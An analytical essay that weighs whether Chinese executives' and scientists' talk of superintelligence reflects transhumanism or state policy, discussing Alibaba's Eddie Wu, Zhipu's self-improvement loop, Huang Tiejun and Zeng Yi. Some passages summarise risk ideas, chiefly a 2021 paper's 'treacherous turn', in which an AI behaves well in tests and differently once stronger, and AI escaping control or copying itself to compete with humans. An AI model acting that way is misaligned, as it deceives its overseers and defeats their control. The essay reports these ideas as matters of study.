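# Chinese Statements on Superintelligence: Do They Show a Transhumanist Outlook or State Policy?

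## Who speaks about AI in China, and what the terms mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The heads of several Chinese companies and state-backed research institutes have said publicly that it is coming, and some of them expect AI to keep improving itself without human help. Analysts and officials abroad read these statements for clues to what the Chinese state intends. The speakers may or may not share a transhumanist outlook, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. How much their statements reveal about state policy is a separate question.

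The best-known case is a September 2025 speech by Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. He told the firm's annual conference that human-level AI now looked certain, and that development would continue to a superintelligence able to "self-iterate and evolve". The newsletter ChinaTalk (2025) called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. According to *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), in which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises an NBC News article, Alibaba's stance challenged the common belief that China cares only about practical applications.

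Specialists disagree about what such a speech is evidence of. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, took Wu's words as one sign that the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs) now regards human-level AI as "both attainable and necessary". Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that neither company speeches nor the wording of top policy documents measures how determined China is to push the frontier. Foreign governments may speed up their own work to beat a nonexistent state plan if they mistake a chief executive's forecast for one, or miss a real plan if they dismiss all such talk. The term "Chinese leaders" adds to the confusion because it can mean members of the Politburo, laboratory directors or executives whose companies sell cloud services.

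### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The term is the usual English translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), but *tongyong* can also mean "general-purpose", so the Chinese phrase may describe an ordinary model with many uses. Superintelligence is *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), and speakers often use the English abbreviation ASI.

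Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguished AGI from superintelligence in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng described AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches the human level, and superintelligence as a "life-like entity" that surpasses humans in every respect and would develop a consciousness of its own. Zeng thus adds consciousness to the ordinary definition of superintelligence, which concerns only ability and which a machine could meet without any inner experience. So a Chinese warning about superintelligence may refer to a new kind of being, not the very capable tool a foreign reader would expect.

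Autonomous evolution (*zizhu jinhua*, 自主进化), a common idea in Chinese texts, means that AI will go on improving itself without human direction, but the term doesn't specify how. Recursive self-improvement (*digui ziwo gaijin*, 递归自我改进) is more specific. It means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Qian describes a Tsinghua University proposal for a robot that acts in the physical world and updates its memory, goals and underlying model based on what happens. That would be autonomous evolution, but not necessarily recursive self-improvement, because the robot need not do any AI research. Each round of improvement also takes far longer when it runs through physical experience than when it runs through code.

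An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in AI ability caused by recursive self-improvement. Recent Party writing calls this *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), although *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". Someone can expect autonomous evolution without an intelligence explosion.

These ideas have spread beyond laboratories and company presentations. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, refers to signs that AI is recursively improving itself at an accelerating pace. The committee asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control. Using the vocabulary of self-improvement therefore doesn't prove that a speaker wants AI to improve itself.

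### Four separate claims

Talk of superintelligence tends to bundle together four claims that a person can hold or reject one at a time:

1. Superintelligence will come.
2. Its arrival would be good.
3. Humans should enhance themselves with technology or merge with machines.
4. AI may replace humanity.

Only the third is transhumanist, and only the fourth is successionist, meaning that it treats the replacement of humanity by AI as acceptable or good. In the fourth, "may" means "is permitted to". Someone who warns that AI might push humanity aside is describing a danger, usually in order to prevent it. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese regulators gave such a warning in a 2024 safety framework, where they wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself and competes with humans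 for control.

Wu's prediction at the Alibaba conference, taken alone, is only the first claim. Zeng treats that claim as a serious possibility but does not make the second, because a superintelligence that people hope will be "super-altruistic" might turn out "super-malevolent"; Zeng would rather go slower. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, went as far as the third. In a 2015 article summarised in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang hoped that humanity would transcend its physical limits and merge into the evolution of a "superbrain". He added that he might be too optimistic and that nobody yet knew whether angels or devils would turn up. Merger is close to the fourth claim, because the difference depends largely on how much of a human being is left afterwards. But Huang was writing about humanity being carried along, which is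 different from approving of its removal.

The test also screens out phrases that only sound transhumanist. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI+ policy, a programme for spreading AI through industry, science and government. In the English text in OODA Loop's *China’s State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, the phrase "human-machine symbiosis" appears in a passage about city infrastructure, rural services, government offices and public tenders, though a reader primed by Huang's article might take it to mean a merger of people and machines. The policy also mentions brain-computer interfaces under consumer products, next to the metaverse and low-altitude flight. Neither passage is evidence for or against the third claim.

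### The ranks of authority

How much a statement reveals about policy depends first on who issued it and who must act on it. The table lists the kinds of statement roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Rank | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan and Central Committee documents | Fifteenth five-year plan, March 2026 | Ministries and provinces |
| State Council opinions | AI+ policy, August 2025 | Ministries and provincial governments |
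| Xi Jinping's speeches and Politburo readouts | Study session on AI, April 2025 | Nobody in law, but officials act on them |
| Ministry and standards documents | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Varies: some set requirements for developers, others give guidance |
| City measures | Beijing's measures on general AI, May 2023 | The city's own departments |
| Party press | *Qiushi* on an intelligence explosion, November 2026 | Nobody |
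| State-backed institutes | Zhu Songchun's appeal to state bodies | Nobody |
| Private firms | Eddie Wu's speech, September 2025 | Nobody outside the firm |

Even in top-level Chinese policy documents, the choice of verb affects how much officials are required to do. The fifteenth five-year plan, which sets priorities for ministries and provinces from 2026 to 2030, says that China should "explore pathways" towards AGI, in the translation Qian quotes. "Explore" is a permissive word in Chinese directives. It invites officials to experiment but sets no target they could miss. The State Council's AI+ policy is far more definite. It calls for new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030.

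The State Council issued the AI+ policy as "opinions", a title that misleads in English. OODA Loop, a security-analysis site, is right that these are directives for the bodies that received them, which were every provincial-level government and all the State Council's own ministries. On firms' own use of AI, however, the State Council wrote only that it would "encourage qualified enterprises" to build the technology into their planning and business processes. That wording doesn't support OODA Loop's broader claim that compliance is expected at every level of society, including enterprises.

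At a Politburo study session, an expert lectures China's top leaders on one subject and Xi then gives a speech on it. The sessions take place roughly every six weeks, and only two have been on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025, according to the translator's notes to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), said the sessions' uses include sending signals to lower officials and building consensus at the top. Xi's speeches at these sessions are not law, but officials respond to them. Johnson reports that in June 2025 the industry ministry held a meeting to study Xi's latest instructions and told its units to plan the development of large models.

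In the official account of the April 2025 session, Xi called for self-reliance, a strong orientation towards applications, and AI that stays safe and controllable. The account does not mention AGI or superintelligence. No serving senior Chinese official has endorsed superintelligence on record. Johnson nevertheless sees AGI as a goal in Xi's speeches, arguing that the 2018 address presupposed this ambition "even if the term itself was not used". That could be true, but it is hard to test, because speeches with and without the term would both count as support. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured at the session, has his own views on AGI, but they do not show that the session covered it, because the official account gives no details of his lecture.

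Ministry and standards documents differ in how much they require. TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The drafters say they aim to build consensus on practice, which reads as guidance. The regulator's joint guidelines of May 2026 on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) go further and, according to The Straits Times, require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent.

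Cities have written about AGI more freely than the central government has. Beijing's municipal measures of 2023, as Johnson describes them, called for pooled computing power, open training datasets and new paths towards AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Johnson treats these measures and similar schemes elsewhere as local governments carrying out a central plan, but some of the schemes may have a more modest aim. Anhui province, for example, co-hosted a contest in "general AI" that drew more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winning projects that settled there. "General-purpose AI" would describe a contest in applications just as well as "AGI".

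Articles in the Party press are not binding, but some are authoritative. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, warned in November 2026 that in an intelligence explosion AI could form goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy whom jacquesthibs cites, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some may still read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. An interview in a state newspaper has less authority, and China Daily noted that Zeng's remarks did not necessarily represent its views.

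Speakers at the bottom of the table are often addressing officials above them. CSET found that Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute in Beijing, told high-level state bodies that the institute's AGI project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's nuclear, missile and space programmes of the Mao era. This looks like a pitch to the state. It shows what Zhu wanted officials to believe, but we would need other evidence, such as budgets or directives, to know whether they did.

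### The state-backed institutes

The Chinese government chose regional laboratories backed by money from wealthy cities, rather than concentrating AI research in a few national ones (The Diplomat, 2023). Three of these regional laboratories matter most here.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was founded in 2018 with support from the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. It is a nonprofit that does its own research and trains people for the wider field. Huang Tiejun, who wrote the "superbrain" article, is its chairman and former president, and Wang Zhongyuan is its director.

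The same city government and ministry founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020, together with leading universities. Johnson also lists the Ministry of Education among its backers. Zhu, its director, came from the University of California, Los Angeles. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* singles out BIGAI among Chinese laboratories for openly embracing AGI as its sole mission. BIGAI has taken the unusual approach of building systems that learn a wide range of tasks from little data, instead of building very large language models.

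Shanghai's city government supported the third, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also in 2020. Zhou Bowen, formerly of IBM and the online retailer JD.com, has led it since 2024. According to MERICS's *Shanghai AI Lab*, a profile by a German institute that studies China, the laboratory also leads work in China on standards for large language models, which brings it closer to regulation than a purely scientific body would be. It is still not a government office. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* lists it as "government-backed", but places the think tank CAICT inside the industry ministry.

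The Chinese Academy of Sciences is much older and larger than any of these. It is a national institution under the State Council, with many research institutes. Zeng works at its Institute of Automation, and its Institute of Software opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. The academy also elects distinguished scientists as "academicians", an honour that does not make them its employees. For example, Zhang Bo, an academician whose views on AI risk foreign writers sometimes quote, heads an institute at Tsinghua University.

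These scientists receive state money, but that does not make them spokesmen. Logogram, a newsletter on Chinese AI, judges that prudent experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and that a prominent one may sometimes repeat a message when told to. But where the leadership has not settled its view, experts have considerable room to say what they think. In 2023, for example, Huang signed an open letter asking AI developers everywhere to pause work on their largest models for six months. Most of the remarks Logogram collected were in Chinese, and many were made to audiences in China, so they were probably not staged for foreigners.

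## What company executives say about superintelligence

### Eddie Wu's road to superintelligence

Eddie Wu gave his September 2025 speech at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual trade event in Hangzhou for developers and customers. According to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he treated AGI as certain but gave it the fairly modest purpose of freeing people from 80 per cent of their routine work. He had larger hopes for superintelligence, which he said could create "super scientists" who would solve open problems in medicine, materials, energy and climate, and might make interstellar travel possible.

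Wu divided the road to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, models learned from people by training on text from the internet, and became able to converse and reason. In the second, a person sets a goal, and AI assists by breaking it into steps, using software tools and writing code. Wu placed the industry at this stage in 2025. In the third, which he called "self-iteration", AI surpasses humans.

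In Wu's account, self-iteration requires access to raw data from the physical world and self-learning. Wu argued that today's models mostly learn from what people have already summarised, which limits how far they can get beyond human knowledge. He gave the example of a car company that plans next year's model from customer surveys and brainstorming. He thought an AI with all the underlying data about the vehicle could design a far better car. Through self-learning, models would build their own training infrastructure, improve their data pipelines and upgrade their own architectures. Each interaction with the world would also adjust their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Many such cycles would produce an early form of superintelligence.

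A model that redesigns its own architecture is recursively self-improving in the strict sense, while one that learns from factories and vehicles would improve far more slowly. Qian stresses the physical side of Wu's account and sees it as part of a wider Chinese preference for learning through contact with the world. The transcript supports that reading, but Wu also described the faster process and did not say which would matter more. He gave no date for superintelligence, saying only that after "that singularity" technology would advance faster than people can imagine.

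Wu then turned to Alibaba's products. He said large models would become the next operating system and a "Super AI Cloud" the next computer, and that perhaps only five or six such clouds would exist worldwide. Alibaba was already carrying out a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan (US$52 billion) on AI infrastructure, and Wu promised to spend more, as TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) also reported. He expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

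NBC News, in the article that CSET summarised, reported that four words on a giant screen, "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", drove Alibaba's stock to "historic levels". The slogan probably had less effect than that suggests. On the same day Alibaba promised the extra spending, launched its largest model, announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia and said it would open cloud regions in three new countries, any of which could have moved the price. The price wasn't a record either, because the shares had traded far higher in October 2020.

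Near the end, Wu asked how people would live alongside an intelligence greater than their own. He was optimistic, predicting that agents and robots would work day and night in every household and factory, and that each person might have the equivalent of 100 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) working for them. Wu thus claims that superintelligence will come and that it will be good. He does not claim that humans should merge with machines or suggest that AI may replace humanity. In his picture, people become more powerful by having machines work for them, without altering their own bodies or brains. He doesn't discuss how people would keep control of a system that rewrites itself.

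In November 2025, Wu again described a similar path to superintelligence at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost. At the next Apsara Conference, in September 2026, he forecast that machines would eventually do 99.9 per cent of cognitive work. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* reports that he also said machines do less than 3 per cent of all thinking today and that machine thinking could reach 1,000 times human thinking. The 1,000-fold and 99.9 per cent figures are equivalent, since a thousand parts of machine thinking to one part of human thinking is 99.9 per cent of the total. Getting there from 3 per cent would require the ratio of machine to human thinking to rise about 30,000-fold.

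Wu's 2026 forecast was about the amount of thinking machines will do. Machines could do a thousand times more thinking than humans without any single system being cleverer than the best people. The forecast is therefore mainly about demand for chips and data centres, and Wu used the same speech to unveil a new chip and set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Yicai's account of the speech doesn't mention superintelligence.

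### Recursive self-improvement in 2026

The most detailed Chinese company statements on recursive self-improvement come from Zhipu, a developer of large language models known abroad as Z.ai. Its founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, is also a professor at Tsinghua University. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The company's own announcement is more measured. According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), a report on the Phoenix news site, the next model in Zhipu's GLM series is to train in environments that the previous one built. The report adds that Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan in September 2026 and earmarked 60 per cent of it for recursive self-improvement.

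Under Zhipu's plan, models would generate training data by playing against one another and checking the results, and people would inspect samples. Agents would collect real-world tasks, attempt them and write the programs that verify the answers. Models would also help improve the software that trains and runs them. The word "fully" overstates this, since Zhipu says only that it will no longer depend entirely on human labelling.

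On 17 September, Tang reported a first infrastructure result in a post on X that 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) covered. Zhipu had to get the model GLM-5.3-Flash running on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. An agent powered by GLM-5.3 did most of the work, and within two weeks the system's throughput, the amount it processes in a given time, had roughly tripled.

According to Tang, the agent usually got stuck because it couldn't tell why a change had made things worse, and rarely because it couldn't write the code. A full test took hours and might show only that throughput had dropped by 20 per cent, without showing why. So the engineers built tools that let the agent quickly check whether a calculation was correct, see where the time was going and find which option worked best under which conditions. In one case the agent found that a data transfer was not running in parallel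 with other work as it should have been. Its fix cut the overhead from more than 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that the smallest loop already existed. Humans still set the goals, build the feedback tools and review every high-risk change. His description is fair if "loop" is meant narrowly, because faster software makes a model cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Any gain in intelligence would have to come from the next step described in 吕's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026), in which each task the agent completes can become a training exercise for its successor. In October, the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) judged the whole Chinese field similarly in *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* (2026). It concluded that nobody dares to let AI alter a model's parameters, but everyone is changing the systems that build AI.

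Other companies have said less. Tencent's chief AI scientist, quoted by jacquesthibs, called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". "Plain" could mean obviously right or nothing special, and neither meaning shows where the scientist thinks the process will lead. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its newly committed code, but Qian points out that it did not mention recursive self-improvement. Moonshot, like MiniMax and Zhipu, is investing heavily in coding agents, but that doesn't show what its founders expect.

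Qian reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2025 that the company had bet on three paths to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (handling images and other kinds of input as well as text). Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, went further in a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). The post is personal and does not represent DeepSeek's position. Liu expected to be matched by AI at specialist programming within a year and imagined two futures. In one, living standards rise for everybody. In the other, a tiny minority controls the best AI and achieves something close to "machine ascension". That phrase is the most transhumanist in any of these statements, but Liu uses it to describe the future to be avoided.

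Some executives reject superintelligence as a subject altogether. According to Qian's summary, Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei argues that China focuses on using AI to solve practical development problems, while the United States pursues AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence.

### Belief, money or imitation

Executives may talk about superintelligence because they believe what they say, because it helps them raise money and recruit, or because they are copying American companies. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person, but they predict different behaviour.

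Executives who believe what they say about superintelligence should spend money that would be wasted if they were wrong, and tell every audience much the same thing. Zhipu does fairly well on both counts. It has set aside about 20 billion yuan for recursive self-improvement. On the same day as the post on X, which is blocked in mainland China, Tang told a packed classroom at Tsinghua that AGI and superintelligence were the next main goals for AI models. He added that models should learn to remember, evolve and complete long tasks by themselves, according to 快科技's *智谱AI创始人唐杰在清华开讲AI前沿课* (2026). The spending is not conclusive evidence of belief, though, because automating engineering work pays off even if superintelligence never arrives.

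The evidence for Wu's belief is weaker. Data centres earn money from ordinary cloud customers whether or not superintelligence arrives, and Alibaba had committed the 380 billion yuan before the speech. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, the writer Afra Wang (2025) also described a "faith gap" across China's AI industry, where people talk about AGI constantly but don't believe in it.

If executives talk about superintelligence to raise money, they should do so mostly around share listings, financing and product launches, and they should present their own company's product as essential. Wu's speech fits this almost perfectly, since his path to superintelligence depends on a handful of giant clouds and Alibaba owns one of the candidates. In an interview just before Zhipu's stock market listing, as Qian notes, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, described an AI that learns by acting in the world and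 correcting itself. Tang's post came a week after the financing and three days after Yicai, which published 吕, reported steep falls in the shares of Hong Kong's two leading large-model companies.

Recruitment may play a part at Tsinghua. Tang's students must build a small language model from scratch and then train agents, and Tang assigns heavy homework to deter less committed students. A company like Zhipu would want to hire the students who finish.

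Still, Tang keeps mentioning AI's limits, which a pure sales pitch would probably leave out. In October 2026 Tang told a conference that AI now had to learn from humans how to solve complex problems, as 东方财富网's *智谱唐杰：以前AI从数据中学习，现在AI要向人类学习* (2026) reported. A listed company's legal reasons to be careful about its claims would not require its founder to volunteer doubts on stage.

If Chinese executives are imitating American companies, they should adopt American terms soon after those companies do, and have the same technical picture in mind. Their vocabulary fits this explanation. Wang thought that Wu's speech borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley, whose companies Chinese founders study closely. Investors might reward such borrowing. In Wang's interview *Topology of "China AI"*, an unnamed engineer at a large Chinese technology company said that OpenAI had set the benchmark for what foreign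 investors should fund, while investors in China had no common standard of their own. The timing also fits. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, described a cycle in which AI that is good at coding and research produces the next generation of models. By June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) was reporting that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap, and Tang's post followed in September.

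Wu's technical account matches the American one less closely, because the American account relies on AI that writes code and Wu also wanted raw data from the physical world. Zhipu's loop is much closer to the American one, but it isn't necessarily a copy, because any company whose model writes good code has an obvious reason to use it on its own software.

On balance, financial motives best explain when and where Wu spoke, and imitation explains many of the words he chose. The case for sincere belief is strongest for Tang, who says the same things to students as to investors, and for Liu, who had nothing to sell and was mourning the loss of a craft.

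### AGI but not superintelligence?

Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. In November 2026, jacquesthibs updated that view, writing that his impression was that Chinese AI companies are now, or are becoming, "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". He suspected that this shapes how they think about risk. A company that expects AI to level off near human ability would worry about misuse and lost jobs, but would have less reason to worry about a system that people couldn't control.

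Much of what these executives say concerns AGI rather than something beyond it. Liang describes three paths to AGI. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang calls recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI, although in American discussions that process usually leads well beyond AGI. Even Wu, who names superintelligence as the goal, describes it as a tireless workforce that builds software overnight on a single instruction, which is roughly what someone who believed only in AGI would expect.

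But the claim is too strong if it means that these companies don't aim at superintelligence. Wu said outright that AI would not stop at AGI. Tang told the Tsinghua students that both AGI and superintelligence were goals, and 华尔街见闻's *挤爆了！智谱创始人唐杰清华开课首日座无虚席* also reports this. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report by researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies, sets out five stages towards AI that improves without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). Yicai Global's August 2026 opinion article *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* says that the world's leading technology companies are turning from AGI to superintelligence, but it names no Chinese executive who has said so.

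The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that some executives have adopted superintelligence as a goal without working through what it would mean. Wu's speech is the clearest example because it is optimistic and does not discuss control. Tang is a partial exception, having warned, according to Li, that self-improving AI would create new risks for human oversight. What executives leave out is also hard to interpret in China, since censorship may be the reason. Liu stopped describing the happier future, remarking that the post might not otherwise get past the censors.

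### What would make an executive's words official

An executive's statement would carry official weight if the state controlled the company, if the speaker held a Party or government post and spoke in that role, or if a government body had commissioned or approved the text. A Party committee within the company is not enough, because China's Company Law provides for Party organisations in companies of every kind but gives them a leading role in major business decisions only in state-owned or state-controlled companies.

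None of the statements described here shows a tie to state policy. The transcript of Wu's 2025 speech contains no reference to the Party, the government or a state plan, although the State Council had issued its AI+ policy only a month earlier. Yicai Global reports that Hangzhou's local government is a partner in the Apsara Conference, but helping to host a trade event does not mean that the city adopts the keynote speaker's forecasts. Tang has a closer connection to the state because Tsinghua is a public university, but Tang was teaching a machine learning course, not announcing policy.

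The state's influence is easier to see in what executives avoid saying. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, publicly criticised China's financial regulators, and the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, planned as the largest in history, was abruptly cancelled. Wang writes that large companies then stopped describing grand visions of the future and talked about compliance and stability instead. Given this caution, Wu must have judged in 2025 that superintelligence was a safe subject for a keynote. He gave similar speeches over the following year, including one at Wuzhen, where Chinese officials are among the hosts. This suggests that the authorities tolerate such talk, but it doesn't show that they share the goal.

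## What the heads of state-backed institutes have written

Ten years before Eddie Wu's speech, Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, was writing about machines that would surpass humans. Unlike Wu, he was not selling cloud services. He and other scientists at state-funded institutions have described advanced AI in journal papers, essays and interviews, most of them in Chinese. Their hopes go further than Wu's and their warnings are far more detailed, and often the same scientist has published both.

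### Huang Tiejun, from the "superbrain" to the path to AGI

In the 2015 article, Huang asked whether a machine could match or surpass the human brain. According to Logogram, he found no fundamental barrier, because engineers could approximate the brain either physically or in a simulation. The machine would also have better components than a living brain and could run without stopping, cooperate with other machines on any scale and recursively improve itself. Huang thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

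He hoped that humanity would merge into the superbrain's evolution, partly because he guessed that the superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people are. But none of the advantages he listed would make a mind generous, and his remark about angels and devils suggests that he knew this.

In *Brain-like Machine*, Huang, Yu and Liu (2019) proposed copying the brain's structure first, then training the copy until it works like a brain, and only then using it to learn how brains produce intelligence. They rejected the common view that scientists must understand intelligence before they can build it, because that would require solving a harder problem first.

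Copying the brain's structure requires a map of roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and the paper forecasts a detailed map within 20 years. It also requires new hardware, because ordinary computers are badly suited to the job. The paper estimates that simulating a human brain in real time, even with a simplified model of the neuron, would take about 100 machines like Sunway TaihuLight, then China's fastest supercomputer. Electronic neurons could run much faster than living ones, and a system at Heidelberg University already ran 10,000 times faster than biology. The paper forecasts that in about 20 years a machine could have a structure close to the brain's and performance "far beyond" it.

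Huang's 2019 paper put a machine more powerful than AGI about 20 years away, around 2039. Logogram finds that his forecast for AGI has stayed close to 2045 since 2015. That is roughly right, although the 2019 date is somewhat earlier and for a more powerful machine. In 2024 he again said 20 years. He predicted that AI would by then perceive the world as people do and do anything they can, but orders of magnitude faster, and he wondered what would be left for humans to do. Since he gave the same interval both times, the date is probably a rough guess.

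Huang also co-wrote an early Chinese paper on the dangers of such a machine. The six co-authors included Gao Wen, who had lectured at the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI. The paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), was part of an advisory project for the Chinese Academy of Engineering. It uses the term *qiang rengong zhineng* (强人工智能) for AGI, literally "strong AI", which often implies a mind as well as abilities. It says AGI might become a "machine with a soul".

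They identified three sources of danger. First, people cannot explain what a model is doing, so they cannot check what is influencing its decisions. Second, algorithms and hardware fail in ways their designers did not foresee, as when a European rocket was lost because a number had more digits than the hardware could hold. Third, a conscious system might escape control. People would design the first version and the rules by which it develops, but the system would then write better rules for itself and, through recursive self-improvement, move far beyond what people understand.

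Liu and colleagues doubted that testing would reveal the problem, because a system that can plan may behave well in early tests and differently once it is stronger. They called this a "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the paper. To show how hard it is to specify a goal, they also used the familiar example of an AI told to make people smile, which could make them happy or could stimulate their facial muscles.

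The remedies Liu and colleagues proposed are less convincing. They called for research into how models work, fixed rules that block certain actions, and monitoring that interrupts a system when it misbehaves. They also suggested giving AGI human values by simulating evolution, but conceded that this would be extremely difficult and might require emulating a whole brain. Logogram calls the paper meandering and points out that it treats consciousness as something to develop in one passage and as a threat in another. The paper is similarly inconsistent about learning, since Liu and colleagues wanted AGI to learn how to learn but concluded that it should serve people passively "rather than learning on its own initiative".

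Even so, they wrote in 2021, more than five years before *Qiushi* issued its warning, that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. They wanted humanity to design "a controlled intelligence explosion", with the right starting conditions and acceptable consequences, but did not ask researchers to stop. CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2021, was warier and recommended a cautious approach to AGI research itself. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, so it is much closer to government than BAAI is.

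Huang often discussed risk after ChatGPT was released. He distinguished sudden dangers, which alarm people at once as the first atomic bomb did, from slow ones, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser and the flood of poor text from language models. He signed the 2023 pause letter, but in a 2025 interview he seemed to favour better defences over slowing down, saying that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He also credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model. Logogram finds that implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Huang has called for investment in dealing with risks to match the enthusiasm for development, but he doubted that this would happen. BAAI has not produced much safety research.

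He has also described a positive mission for AGI as the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation. It would help people deal with climate change and "transcend the limitations of the human body", and it would expand into space while humans watched over the Earth. The phrase about the body is transhumanist in the ordinary sense. The plan for space is harder to classify because it gives humans and machines separate futures, whereas in 2015 Huang had hoped they would merge.

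By 2026 Huang thought that researchers had found the way to AGI. He explained why in an interview with the Chinese science outlet The Intellectual, translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. The interview was prompted by a paper in *Nature* on Emu3, a BAAI model that handles text, images and video by a single method. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, a small unit of data such as a word or part of an image, and training adjusts the model when a prediction is wrong. It uses a transformer, a type of neural network that computes how each token in a sequence relates to the others. Huang compared this process to evolution, with the transformer as the organism's structure and the data as the environment that shapes it. He argued that only language data were running out, and that measurements of molecules and materials could keep models improving because the world is infinitely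 complex.

The claim that the path "has been found" is easy to overstate, because Huang used two definitions of AGI. He believed AGI already existed if the term means a system able to do a wide variety of tasks as humans do, but he considered the question open if it requires self-awareness. The first definition is close to "general-purpose AI", the more modest meaning of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and is much weaker than the machine with a soul in the 2021 paper.

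Huang had also changed his mind about the route to AGI. In 2019 he and his co-authors wrote that running neural networks as software on ordinary computers was a stopgap until brain-like hardware arrived. He now thinks transformers, which are neural networks run in this way, lead to AGI. He has been more consistent in favoring building first and understanding later. He told Geopolitechs that the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a mature theory of aerodynamics, and that people who insist on a complete theory might not build AI even in 300 years.

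That analogy is a fair argument about capability, but it does not help with control. Early aviators could crash, learn and build another aircraft. In 2021 Huang and his co-authors worried about a system that people might have to get right the first time, and the first protection they proposed was to verify its theoretical foundations. Huang does not discuss risk in the interview, but he was not asked about it, so his silence doesn't show that he has stopped worrying.

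### Zeng Yi, Zhang Bo and the problem of control

Zeng Yi makes the clearest case for going slowly. A commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng in February 2026, after an open letter had called for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence. In the excerpts in *China Daily*, Zeng argues that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could be disastrous, because the system's abilities would amplify it.

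Zeng doubts that current training could prevent this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like those rated highly. Zeng expects this method to fail for superintelligence. One likely reason is that people cannot reliably rate what they don't understand, and Zeng says they could not understand many of a superintelligence's thoughts. Zeng thinks developers can handle more ordinary problems, such as leaks of private data and disinformation, by repeatedly attacking a model, repairing its defences and testing it again.

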